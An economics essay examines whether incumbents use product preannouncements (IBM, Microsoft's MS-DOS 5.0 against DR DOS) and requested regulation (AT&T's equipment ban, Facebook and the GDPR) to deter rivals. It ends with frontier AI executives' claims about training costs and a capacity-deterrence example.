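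The evidence gives less support to the argument that broken promises quickly destroy a seller's credibility. Control Data's complaint described an earlier IBM scientific computer, almost certainly Stretch, which IBM announced in 1956 and first delivered in 1961. According to the complaint, IBM postponed delivery at least four times, halved the machine's power and delivered fewer than a dozen. Yet many buyers of scientific computers still seem to have waited for the machine IBM announced in 1964. IBM's reputation in business computing may have mattered more to them than its record with very fast machines. The settlement, the only direct penalty IBM paid, came more than eight years after the 1964 announcement.

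Buyers who waited for the Model 91 went without a faster computer for up to three years. If Control Data lost anything like 50 orders, most of these buyers never received a Model 91, because only about 11 went to customers. But they could have bought a 6600 at any time, and those who already owned IBM equipment might have had good reasons to wait.

### Microsoft and the settlement Judge Sporkin refused

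The Federal Trade Commission began investigating Microsoft in 1990. Microsoft said the investigation covered whether it had announced a non-existent version of its operating software to stop computer makers from choosing a competitor's. The commissioners split two to two in 1993 and took no action. The Justice Department then took up the investigation, and in July 1994 it filed a complaint and a proposed settlement. Both dealt mainly with Microsoft's licences. Under a "per processor" licence, a computer maker paid Microsoft for every machine it sold, including those that ran a competitor's operating system. Neither the complaint nor the settlement mentioned vaporware.

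American law requires a judge to decide whether such a settlement is in the public interest. Judge Stanley Sporkin of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this one in his *Memorandum Opinion* of 14 February 1995. He found that the government had told him too little about its investigation, that the settlement covered too few products, and that its enforcement provisions were weak. He also found that it did not address other practices that could preserve Microsoft's monopoly. Of these, vaporware worried him most. Customers were reluctant to leave an operating system that had so many programs, so Sporkin reasoned that Microsoft could keep them from switching to a better product just by saying that it would soon have one as good.

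Two internal documents from Microsoft employees' performance evaluations described using early announcements against Borland, a competing software company. In one, an employee listed among his achievements "QB3 preannounce to hold off Turbo buyers". QB3 was a Microsoft programming product, and Turbo was Borland's competing product. In the other, an employee described a plan to announce products early, with an aggressive publicity campaign, to reduce Borland's advantage from being first. Microsoft accepted that the documents were genuine but called the practice legitimate. Its lawyer said that "vaporware" should apply only if no product existed at all when the company announced it, and that he would advise Microsoft to continue the practice.

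The U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum Of The United States Of America*, filed in January 1995, had taken a narrower view of the law than Sporkin. It argued that an early announcement was illegal only if it was knowingly false and helped the company gain, keep or use market power. The department knew of no case in which a court had found that a false announcement had enough effect on the market to be illegal. It also argued that wanting to take sales from a competitor proves nothing, since every company that improves a product or cuts a price wants the same.

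The federal appeals court reversed Sporkin's decision later in 1995 because he had reviewed more than the law allowed. The court did not rule on whether Microsoft had used vaporware. The settlement took effect on 21 August 1995 (Jackson, 1997, *United States v. Microsoft Corp*).

The Borland documents are good evidence that Microsoft employees timed announcements to stall a competitor and expected their managers to approve. The documents do not show that anyone knowingly gave a false date or described a feature falsely. An announcement can be accurate and still be meant to stop people from buying something else. Proving deceit would require evidence of what the company believed about its own schedule.

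### MS-DOS and DR DOS

Such evidence came closest to being heard in court in a dispute over MS-DOS, then the operating system on most personal computers. In June 1990, Digital Research released a competing system, DR DOS 5.0, with features that Microsoft's existing version lacked. Microsoft had told the trade press and computer makers that spring about its next version, MS-DOS 5.0, and had suggested that it might be ready as early as August. MS-DOS 5.0 went on sale on 6 June 1991.

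The software company Caldera later bought DR DOS and sued Microsoft in 1996. Its brief, reprinted in Techrights' *Interesting Document About Microsoft's Injuries to Industry, Using Vapourware* (2008), quotes an internal report describing an "aggressive leak" campaign for MS-DOS 5.0. The stated aims were to build anticipation and reduce any excitement about DR DOS. When the magazine *PC Week* reported on the tactic, the Microsoft executive Brad Silverberg wrote to say that the leaks had not come from Microsoft. Mark Chestnut, who managed the campaign, testified years later that "we were calling them, basically". His performance review credited him with telling nearly all of Microsoft's computer-maker customers about the new version and so weakening Digital Research's chance to sell to them.

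In October 1990 another executive, Nathan Myhrvold, wrote a memo about a different competitor, Sun Microsystems. He wrote that the purpose of announcing early was to "freeze the market" among computer makers and software developers. Elsewhere he wrote that Microsoft had used the same method against VisiOn, an early competitor to Windows, and that "It sure worked". VisiOn did fail, but Myhrvold could not know how it would have done without the Windows announcement, and he had reason to make the tactic sound powerful.

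The brief is less conclusive on whether the MS-DOS date was false. It calls Microsoft's internal schedules "fake" and cites Microsoft's later review of the project as confirmation that one of them was unrealistic. A Microsoft developer testified that any schedule is "largely meaningless" until a new operating system's features have been settled, and Microsoft was still adding features in July 1990. But according to the same review, competition from DR DOS was an important reason for those additions. The August date could therefore have been an honest but careless estimate in April that became impossible once Microsoft decided to match its competitor. In that case, Microsoft should have corrected the date promptly, but according to Caldera it moved the date back in small steps to keep customers waiting.

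Caldera, which was seeking damages, selected all these quotations. Microsoft (1999) replied that there was "simply no factual basis" for Caldera's claims and that the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department had already found many of them groundless. Microsoft overstated what the agencies had done. The commission had deadlocked, and the Justice Department had told Sporkin that it took no view on whether the vaporware allegations were valid. On 28 June 1999 the court refused to dismiss Caldera's claim about early announcements (opinion reprinted by Edward Elgar), and the judge evidently thought a jury should hear it. The companies settled in January 2000, before trial.

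The announcements' effect on DR DOS is hard to separate from that of Microsoft's licences. A computer maker with a per-processor licence had to pay for MS-DOS even on machines it sold with DR DOS, which gave it a strong reason to stay with Microsoft regardless of any announcement. Digital Research kept developing DR DOS and released version 6.0 in September 1991, and Novell released version 7 after taking over the product. Control Data also continued, introducing a successor to the 6600 in the month it sued IBM. If the announcements worked, they reduced what these companies earned from their lead without driving them out of the market.

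The results for buyers were mixed. People who waited for MS-DOS 5.0 spent up to ten extra months with an older version that Caldera called buggy and bloated. The new version could switch between tasks and restore deleted files, features that Microsoft added because DR DOS had them. Buyers therefore benefited from competition from DR DOS even if they never used it, and would have lost that benefit if early announcements had made such products unprofitable to develop.

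### How late software usually was

*Truth or Consequences* (2001), by Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao, examined 123 software products announced between 1985 and 1995. More than half shipped within three months of the promised date, and the average delay was 3.5 months. MS-DOS 5.0's ten-month delay was nearly three times the average.

The three researchers tested whether any of the delays were deliberate. Predicting when a product will be finished is harder two years ahead than two months ahead, so if the delays were honest mistakes, products announced further ahead should have slipped by more. But the length of a delay had almost no correlation with how far ahead the company had announced the product (0.02, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The researchers concluded that some companies had given false dates on purpose, to discourage others from developing competing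 products.

However, honest companies could have produced the same pattern. Many delays arise in the last months of a project, when testing reveals faults, and these would be about as long whether the company had announced the product early or late. Distant forecasts are more uncertain and so miss by more, but if some are much too pessimistic and others much too optimistic, the average delay need not grow. Companies that announce far ahead may also be larger and better at planning, which would hide the effect of a longer horizon. With only 123 products in the sample, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.2.

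The average also leaves out the most important cases, products that never appeared, such as the Model 92, because a delay can be measured only if the product eventually ships. The figures show that most announcements in these years were not empty, but they are weak evidence about how many announcements of late products were lies.

Evidence that announcements affect competing products is easier to find in the home video industry. In the late 1990s a format called DIVX competed with the DVD. According to Choi and colleagues, David Dranove and Neil Gandal found in 2003 that the early announcement of DIVX slowed the adoption of DVD players. An announcement can make buyers wait even when it is true.

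### When lying pays

Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm built a model to test the claim by Fisher and his colleagues that reputation keeps companies honest. A company develops two products in sequence, and each may turn out good or poor. Before each one goes on sale, the company privately learns its quality and tells buyers what to expect. Buyers can wait for it or buy an existing product now, and the company always wants them to wait. Its claims about the second product are worthless because it has no later sales to protect, but if it lies about the first, it can lose buyers' trust in the next round.

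Suppose a company earns 10 from a good product and 4 from a poor one if buyers wait for it, and nothing if they don't. It values second-round profits at 60 percent of first-round profits. Half of all companies are innovative and have an 80 percent chance of producing a good product in each round, while the other half have a 20 percent chance. Buyers wait if they think a product is at least as likely to be good as poor. A company whose first product is poor can lie and earn 4 now, but buyers will find out and won't wait for its second. If it admits the truth, it earns nothing now, but buyers conclude that it is innovative and wait for its second product.

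| Chance that the second product is good | Value of lying about the first | Value of telling the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.6 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4) = 5.28 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.6 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4) = 3.12 |

The innovative company tells the truth because it will probably have something good to sell next time, while the other company lies. Buyers know this, but they still wait when a company announces that its first product will be good, because five out of nine such announcements are true. Some companies therefore profit from lying even though every lie is exposed and punished. In the general model, every company above a certain level of ability is honest and the rest lie.

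This answers the claim that lying would never be worthwhile, but Choi and colleagues otherwise side with Fisher. In their model, buyers are better off on average when companies may make announcements, because they discount what they hear but still learn something from it. Their 2005 companion paper, *Strategic Product Pre-announcements in Markets with Network Effects*, finds the same for products that become more useful as more people adopt them, such as operating systems. In Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's 1986 model of such markets, however, even a truthful announcement can do harm, because the people who wait and then adopt the new product leave earlier buyers stranded with an old one that nobody else is using.

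The model only partly fits IBM and Microsoft. It suggests that strong developers should be the most careful about their promises, and both companies were strong developers with many future products to sell. But buyers in the model punish a lie by refusing to wait for the next product, which is difficult if they depend on the company's other products. A business whose programs all ran on MS-DOS could have little choice but to wait for the next version, even if it was angry about a missed date.

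The model also leaves out the harm that Control Data and Caldera complained of. It assumes that many competing suppliers sell the existing product and make no profit, so an announcement cannot ruin any of them. Digital Research had spent heavily on DR DOS and expected to recover the money in the months before Microsoft caught up. If a false release date takes away those months, buyers may lose little on the current product but lose more later, when companies decide that new products are not worth developing. Choi and colleagues list the effect of announcements on innovation as a question for further research.

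## When do technology companies gain from rules they ask for?

A company that wants protection from competitors has reason to address governments as well as customers, because rules, unlike announcements, bind them. But a company may also ask for a rule because the public needs it, or because some rule is coming anyway and the company wants a say in it. The economics of regulation helps to separate these cases by showing which rules would profit the company that requests them.

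### Why an industry might want regulation

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it mostly works to their benefit, though he allowed for exceptions such as heavy taxes on whiskey. He rejected the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. The article became the standard reference on regulatory capture, although it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

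According to Stigler, an industry may want four things from the state: money, control over the entry of new firms, help against substitute products, and enforced prices. Money is less attractive than it seems, because new firms will enter to share a subsidy. Stigler used this to explain why American oil refiners accepted quotas on imported oil instead of cash. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Cash of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the refiners, but they would have had to share it with every new refinery. Stigler thought legal control of entry was far more effective than limit pricing, which means keeping prices low to deter new firms. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

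Stigler's main test concerned trucks, which by the early 1930s were taking freight from the railways. Every state limited their weight. Heavy trucks damage roads, so a legislature that cared only about the public would set looser limits where the roads were good. Stigler also expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways carried freight over long distances, because trucks competed with railways mainly on short trips. Across 48 states, all three factors had the expected effect on the limits for four-wheel trucks, and together they accounted for half of the variation. For six-wheel trucks they accounted for only a quarter, and the link with road quality was weak enough to be due to chance.

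Such correlations cannot show who persuaded the legislators, but the laws of Texas and Louisiana are better evidence. Both states let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. A truck does the same damage to the road in either case, so concern for roads cannot explain the difference.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

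Industries rarely get such rules by openly asking for profit. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) described the alliance that often helps them. Yandle was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission when it was published, and in 1976 he had reviewed proposed regulations for another federal body. He found that many of the regulators knew economics quite well and that some of the businesses were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of the rules. He had expected the regulators to know no economics and the businesses to hate costly rules.

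Yandle's example is the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support it because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. Regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. Yandle thought such efforts succeed most often when the public is already worried about a real problem, since a rule can then move money from one group to another while appearing to serve everyone.

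The Baptists do not need to meet the bootleggers or even know that they exist. A company that sincerely fears its own technology and would also profit from restrictions on it is both Baptist and bootlegger, so outsiders would find it very hard to tell the two motives apart. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude". It lacks a way to tell whether a law would have passed without the bootleggers.

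### How a costly rule can be profitable

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained why a company might support a rule that raises its own costs. They compared raising a rival's costs with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive out a smaller one. The large firm sells more, so it loses money faster than the smaller firm, and it recovers its losses only if the smaller firm leaves the market. Raising a rival's costs is profitable immediately, even if the rival stays, because the rival produces less and the large firm can raise its price or sell more. They noted that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the large firm almost nothing.

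They analysed a market with one large firm and many small ones. The large firm gains from a rule if the price at which it can sell its present output rises by more than its own average cost. For a small change in costs, their condition implies that

price rise = rise in the small firms' marginal cost ÷ [1 + *ε* / ((1 − *σ*) × *ε*ₛ)].

Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit, and *σ* is the large firm's share of the market. When the price rises by 1 percent, customers cut their purchases by *ε* percent and small firms increase their output by *ε*ₛ percent.

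Suppose the large firm has 60 percent of the market, *ε* is 0.5 and *ε*ₛ is 2.5. The bracket then equals 1.5. A rule that adds 3 to the small firms' cost per unit raises the price by 2, so the large firm gains as long as its own cost per unit rises by less than 2. If customers were more willing to go without the product, with an *ε* of 2, the price would rise by only 1, and the large firm would gain only if its cost per unit rose by less than 1.

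Customers usually lose from such a rule because they pay more. But Salop and Scheffman allow that customers may be better off, even at the higher price, if the rule also makes the product more desirable. A safety standard that customers value could therefore benefit both them and the large firm.

Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that early work in this field mostly concerned costs that rise with output. But many rules impose fixed costs, such as an annual audit or a legal department, which are about the same however much a company sells. A fixed cost does not change the most profitable price for a firm already in the market, so it helps an incumbent only if it drives a rival out or stops one from entering.

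### What an exemption changes

Suppose an incumbent earns 100 if it has the market to itself and 60 if it shares it with an entrant, which would earn 15. Without a rule, the entrant comes in. If a rule costs every firm 20, whatever its size, the entrant would lose 5 by entering, so it stays out. The incumbent earns 80 after paying the 20, which is 20 more than it earned without the rule. If the rule exempts small firms, the entrant comes in and the incumbent earns 40 after paying the 20.

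| Rule | Entrant's profit if it enters | Does it enter? | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | Yes | 60 |
| Costs every firm 10 | 5 | Yes | 50 |
| Costs every firm 20 | −5 | No | 80 |
| Costs every firm 50 | −35 | No | 50 |
| Costs 20, small firms exempt | 15 | Yes | 40 |

The incumbent gains only if the cost is more than 15, which keeps the entrant out, and less than 40, which is what the incumbent would lose to competition. If legislators are certain to pass a rule costing 20, exempting the entrant would leave the incumbent 40 worse off. That is twice what the incumbent would gain from the rule without an exemption, compared with no rule. The wording of an exemption may therefore be better evidence of a company's aims than the company's general support for regulation.

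This test works less well for a company that already does what the rule requires and would continue without it. Such a company spends the 20 either way. It earns 40 if it competes with the entrant and 80 if a rule without an exemption keeps the entrant out, so it gains 40 from that rule. A rule that exempts small firms changes nothing for the company, so it can support one at no cost, perhaps to look responsible. Its support is then weak evidence of either greed or public spirit.

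Exemptions can also protect an incumbent by discouraging smaller entrants from growing. Suppose the exempt entrant could double its profit from 15 to 30 by growing past the size limit. It would then have to pay 20 and would keep only 10, so it earns more by staying small. The same problem affects any size limit, including the compute thresholds proposed for AI.

Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government divided up the oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8 percent. Other rules favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman, though he thought Stigler's thesis too absolute. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving to the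 Food and Drug Administration that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close. The same requirement can protect patients and reduce competition, and Peltzman did not conclude that these rules did more harm than good.

### Doing more than the law requires

A regulator may hold back from a strict rule for fear that compliance would be ruinously expensive. Companies know the cost better, but the regulator has little reason to believe a company that says compliance is cheap if that company would profit from the rule. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) shows how such a company can make its claim more credible by adopting the cleaner technology, at its own expense, before the law requires it.

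In one of his examples, an entrant could make a profit without the rule but not with it. With his figures multiplied by 1,000, the incumbent earns 250 using the dirty technology if it has no competitor, and 111 if the entrant comes in. Using the clean technology with no competitor, it earns 191 if compliance is cheap and 141 if it is expensive. Both are more than 111, so the incumbent wants the rule in either case.

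| | Compliance is cheap | Compliance is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Lost now by adopting the clean technology early | 250 − 191 = 59 | 250 − 141 = 109 |
| Gained later if the rule keeps the entrant out | 191 − 111 = 80 | 141 − 111 = 30 |

If the later period counts as much as the present one, the incumbent adopts the technology early only when compliance is cheap. The regulator can therefore trust early adoption as a sign of low costs, and it passes the rule. It knows that the rule will keep the entrant out, but in Denicolò's example the reduction in pollution is worth more than the lost competition.

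Early adoption is a less reliable signal when the future matters more. If the later period counts more than about 3.7 times as much as the present, perhaps because it lasts much longer, an incumbent with high compliance costs also has reason to adopt the technology early, and in the outcome Denicolò considers more reasonable, it sometimes does. The regulator cannot tell whether the incumbent's compliance costs are high or low, so it sometimes passes a rule that does more harm than good. A company that expects decades of monopoly may therefore spend a great deal on safety to win a rule that the public would be better off without.

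Denicolò gives two real cases in which a company supported stricter rules for its own industry. In the 1980s Arco, an oil company, developed a cleaner petrol. It supported California's stricter fuel rules of 1992, which the rest of the industry opposed, and asked the state to base its later standards on Arco's own product. A study by Brown found that the industry became more concentrated afterwards. DuPont made chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In the mid-1980s it left an alliance of producers and began to lobby for tighter limits on these chemicals. It held patents on substitutes and gained considerable market power when the limits came. DuPont's profit is not an argument against the limits, since the ozone layer did need protection.

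Denicolò says his theory applies only under restrictive conditions. Companies also exceed the law to please customers, or to persuade the government that no rule is necessary. A company with the last motive would rather avoid the rule, so its lobbying can help distinguish the explanations. Arco and DuPont both asked for stricter rules while their competitors resisted.

### AT&T and the danger of outside equipment

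For much of the twentieth century, AT&T ran most of the American telephone system and did not let customers attach equipment from anyone else. AT&T wrote the ban into its tariff, the published terms of service that it filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and the FCC let the ban stand for decades. The company defended the ban on safety grounds, arguing that outside equipment could harm a network on which everyone depended.

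The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing the speaker. Its maker had sold it since 1921, and more than 125,000 had gone into use. Telephone companies warned sellers and customers that the tariff forbade it, and some distributors stopped selling it. The maker complained to the FCC in December 1948. The FCC heard final arguments in November 1951, then took more than four years to rule in favour of the telephone companies.

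In *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956), the D.C. Circuit reversed the FCC's decision. The FCC had concluded that the device harmed the telephone system, although it found no physical damage to the telephone companies' facilities. The device could make the user's voice less distinct and up to 13 decibels fainter, but only for the person at the other end of the line. The court saw no findings to support the FCC's conclusion. The telephone companies accepted that a customer could cup a hand around the mouthpiece, which had much the same effect. The court held that customers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". It also thought it unfair that telephone companies could sell equipment until the FCC stopped them, while their competitors had to wait for permission.

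AT&T changed its tariff in 1957 but still banned devices that connected the network to other systems. The Carterfone, sold by the Texas businessman Thomas Carter, was one of these devices. It had a cradle for an ordinary telephone handset and passed sound between the telephone and a two-way radio, so someone in a truck or on an oil rig could talk to someone on the telephone. Carter sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966 and sued AT&T when it enforced its ban. The court referred the matter to the FCC.

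AT&T told the FCC that it needed absolute control over every part of the system because it was responsible for making the system work. It also argued that independent manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. An FCC hearing examiner found the Carterfone harmless but wanted to keep the tariff's general ban because he feared "serious harm to the heart of the nation's communications network". The FCC rejected the ban in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968). It found that nobody had shown that AT&T had to forbid harmless devices in order to run the network, and it faulted the tariff for banning harmless and harmful devices alike. AT&T could still exclude equipment that did damage and set reasonable technical standards.

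AT&T responded with a new tariff that let customers attach their own equipment if they connected it through a protective device that AT&T supplied and charged for. Critics complained to the FCC that AT&T was still assuming harm in advance, because the tariff banned all outside equipment for dialling and other control signals, whether or not it was dangerous. The charge fell on the owners of independent equipment, so it also raised rivals' costs in the way that Salop and Scheffman later described.

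AT&T seems to have had motives besides self-interest. In *Did regulation keep pace with technology?*, the economic historian Peter Temin used company records to describe a committee of engineers who distrusted outsiders and "clothed their fear of the unknown in specific scenarios for disaster". They charged for the protective device because they did not think ordinary telephone customers should pay for other people's experiments with computers. They do not appear to have considered how antitrust lawyers would view the charge. Temin also found that they overlooked the experience of small independent telephone companies, military bases and television networks, which had long connected their own equipment to AT&T's network without apparent trouble. The engineers were probably sincere, but their fears matched their employer's interest and nobody inside the company had much reason to test them.

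The danger was partly real. The National Academy of Sciences, in *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970), told the FCC that uncontrolled connection would be harmful. Faulty equipment could send dangerous voltages or overly strong signals down the line. Telephone lines ran side by side in the same cables, so a strong signal could leak into other people's conversations. It could also overload amplifiers shared by many long-distance calls. Unlike the Hush-A-Phone's muffled sound, these faults would affect people who had not chosen the equipment.

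The academy's panel found that this harm could be prevented either by AT&T's protective devices or by technical standards with properly enforced certification of the equipment, its installation and its maintenance. The panel included an AT&T assistant vice president and a vice president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, along with people from Xerox, the computer maker Univac and a railway. Its finding that certification could protect the network is more persuasive because AT&T's people took part.

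In October 1975 the FCC chose certification. Its 112-page programme let customers connect equipment directly if it met technical criteria, according to the online history History of Computer Communications. The same history describes a dispute from the year before that shows why the criteria were necessary. The Phonemate Corporation wanted to sell an answering machine that ran on four batteries, and AT&T insisted on a protective device. The FCC went to court assuming that four batteries could do no harm, but the machine had a design fault that could cause harm in some circumstances.

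Certification seems to have worked. Temin writes that the protective devices proved unnecessary within a few years. In 2000 the FCC was still using technical criteria to keep equipment from harming the network, and telephone companies had to accept whatever it approved. It proposed to reduce its own role in checking products, which it probably would not have done if approved equipment had been causing serious damage. The FCC's *Transition Process Begins for Part 68 Customer Premises Equipment Certification* (2001) began handing that role to a council sponsored by two industry associations. AT&T had correctly argued that someone must control what people attached to the network, but it was wrong to claim that only AT&T could do so.

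Almost 27 years passed between Hush-A-Phone's complaint and the registration rules, and the delay hurt AT&T's competitors. During that time, AT&T mostly needed only to say that outside equipment might be dangerous, while each competitor had to prove that its own product was safe. This changed when Bernard Strassburg, the FCC official in charge of telephone regulation, required AT&T to explain exactly how a device would damage the network. The FCC had readily accepted vaguer arguments in the 1940s and 1950s.

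By 1970 the FCC may have become too ready to dismiss AT&T's warnings because they served AT&T's interests. MCI, a small company, had asked for permission to sell private lines between St Louis and Chicago over microwave radio. AT&T objected that MCI would take the cheapest and most profitable routes and leave AT&T to serve everyone else. The FCC approved MCI's plan by four votes to three, then received almost 2,000 similar applications. It predicted that competition would threaten only about 3 percent of AT&T's revenue, but MCI went on to challenge AT&T's main long-distance business. Temin writes that the FCC saw AT&T's arguments as "self-serving (which they were) and therefore incorrect (which they were not)". Customers may still have gained from the competition.

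The case also counts against the broad argument in Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that rules written for particular technologies tend to entrench incumbents and that general legal principles usually work better. The FCC's 112 pages were highly specific, but they opened the equipment market, which AT&T had kept closed through a broad claim of responsibility for the whole system. The detailed rule helped entrants because it specified what they had to do and obliged AT&T to accept equipment that complied.

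### Facebook and Europe's privacy law

On 30 March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called in *The Washington Post* for new internet rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and the transfer of data between services. He wanted more countries to adopt laws like the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had applied since 25 May 2018 and limits what companies may do with personal data. He also proposed that every major internet service publish quarterly reports on how well it removed harmful content, and Facebook already published such reports.

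Critics saw an attempt to burden smaller competitors. Dickinson argues more generally that a few large companies gain a lot from badly designed rules while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else, so companies like Google and Facebook are likely to shape the laws meant to restrain them. Zuckerberg understood how regulation could favour his company. He had told Congress in April 2018 that a large company with Facebook's resources could easily comply with rules that a start-up might find difficult. But he offered this as a reason for legislators to be careful, which he would probably not have done if he was planning to exploit the advantage.

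Two studies give good evidence that the GDPR did burden smaller firms. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the law drove about a third of the available apps out of the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. In their model of the market, the law reduced both app use and consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run.

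The drop in new apps is large and its timing fits the law. But the study mainly compared the store before and after May 2018, so other changes at that time could explain part of the drop. The estimates of long-run losses also depend on the model's assumptions and leave out any gains in privacy. Some of the missing apps may have been ones the law was meant to stop.

*Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracks which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of vendors for visitors from the EU fell by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so vendor concentration rose by 17 percent. Most of the increase came from vendors that handled personal data, and from the growing relative shares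 of Google and Facebook.

A vendor can gain market share while losing business. Suppose that websites use a large vendor 50 times and its small competitors 50 times. If these figures fall to 46 and 39, total use drops by 15 percent, but the large vendor's share rises from 50 to 54 percent. Use of a vendor is also not the same as revenue. The study shows that the law hurt small vendors more than large ones, but not that Facebook earned more because of it.

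The effects resemble those in the worked example. The GDPR excuses companies with fewer than 250 employees from some record-keeping, but its main duties apply to firms of every size. Complying may cost a small developer more than its app will ever earn. The law was a much weaker barrier to a rival with money. TikTok, owned by the large Chinese company ByteDance, grew quickly in Europe after the law took effect and became one of Facebook's most serious competitors.

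None of this proves that Facebook sought these effects. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, three years before Zuckerberg praised it, and Facebook had tried to weaken it. In March 2019 the *Observer* described leaked internal documents on the company's lobbying against data privacy laws, including the GDPR. In April 2018, just before the law took effect, Facebook confirmed that it would move about 1.5 billion non-European users from its Irish subsidiary's terms of service to its American ones, which put them beyond the law's reach. Facebook would have had less reason to lobby against the law or move those users if it had seen the GDPR as a way to hurt its competitors.

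Zuckerberg could have changed his mind after seeing the law's effects, and Facebook may have had its own data on them before any academic published a study. But Johnson and his co-authors found that the overall increase in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, three months before Zuckerberg's article, and lasted only among advertising vendors. Advertising is Facebook's main business, so a selfish motive remains possible, but the benefit was narrower than the first week's figures suggest.

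Self-interested motives that do not depend on harming a competitor explain the article at least as well. A year earlier, the public had learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Some regulation was likely whatever Facebook said, and California had already passed a privacy law. A single standard would be cheaper to follow than many different ones. Rules on harmful content would also let Facebook tell angry politicians that somebody else had decided what it should remove.

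The GDPR also became expensive for Facebook. Fines under it can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, so the largest companies face the largest potential fines. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Zuckerberg could not have known about this fine when he recommended the law to other countries in 2019, but he knew the maximum penalty.

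Better evidence of an attempt to exclude competitors would be internal calculations of what a rule would cost them, or lobbying against exemptions for small firms. Facebook's public position in March 2021 is evidence against such an attempt. Zuckerberg proposed to Congress that internet platforms should keep their legal protection for what users post only if they had adequate systems for removing unlawful material, and that the definition of "adequate" could depend on a platform's size. An incumbent trying to keep small competitors out would not normally suggest varying the standard by size, unless it expected legislators to insist on it anyway.

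## Have claims about cost discouraged new AI developers?

An incumbent's claims about cost can keep competitors out only if the incumbent knows something about the cost that they don't. Companies that have trained frontier models meet this condition, because they know what the training cost and a start-up considering it has to guess. Since 2023 their executives have usually described the cost as enormous and rising fast.

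### What the executives said

At an MIT event in April 2023, someone asked Sam Altman about speculation that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train. He replied that it had cost more, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. The cloud provider Lambda had put the cost of GPT-3 at about $4.6 million in 2020, as Fortune (2024) notes, so Altman's answer implied that training costs had risen at least twentyfold in three years. He did not say whether the cost covered a single training run or the whole project.

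He made his New Delhi remark two months later, in answer to a question from Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist who used to run Google in India. Anandan had asked whether a small Indian team could build a foundation model, the general-purpose kind behind ChatGPT. According to DailyAI, he followed "totally hopeless" with "You shouldn’t try, and it’s your job to like trying anyway", and said he believed both. In SightsIn Plus's version, he began with "We will explicitly tell you", which suggests he knew he was saying what an incumbent would say.

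Altman wrote on Twitter a few days later that people had taken the remark out of context, that the question had been about competing with $10 million, and that he still thought this would fail. He explained the remark again on 5 February 2025, on stage in India with the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. According to Storyboard18, he said that he had spoken "at a very specific time" in the growth of AI models, that low-cost models had since become feasible, and that staying at the frontier of pre-training was still expensive. (Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text.) By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown what a cheaper model could do, and Vaishnaw had just announced that India would build its own. Altman was right that the question was about $10 million, but nothing in his original answer limited it to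 2023.

Dario Amodei made the boldest forecasts. According to Fortune, he suggested in August 2023 that models costing more than $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that a $10 billion model might follow by 2025. In June 2024 he told a podcast that current models cost about $100 million and that some models then in training cost closer to $1 billion. He expected training runs costing $10 billion or $100 billion in 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027.

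### Spending that binds a company

Unlike a forecast, a data centre costs money to build. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1977 that an incumbent can keep entrants out by building more capacity than it needs, because it could then raise output and push down the price as soon as a rival appeared. In 1980, Avinash Dixit added that extra capacity deters entrants only if they expect the incumbent to find it profitable to use after they enter. This is most likely when the cost is sunk, meaning that the company cannot recover it by shutting the capacity down.

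Suppose the price of an AI service is 100 minus the number of units sold. Each unit costs 30 for capacity and 10 to run, and an entrant must also spend 200 to develop a model. The incumbent says it will have capacity for 32 units.

| When the entrant decides, the incumbent has | Incumbent sells after entry | Entrant sells | Price | Entrant's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the capacity | 20 | 20 | 60 | 200 |
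| Built the capacity | 32 | 14 | 54 | −4 |

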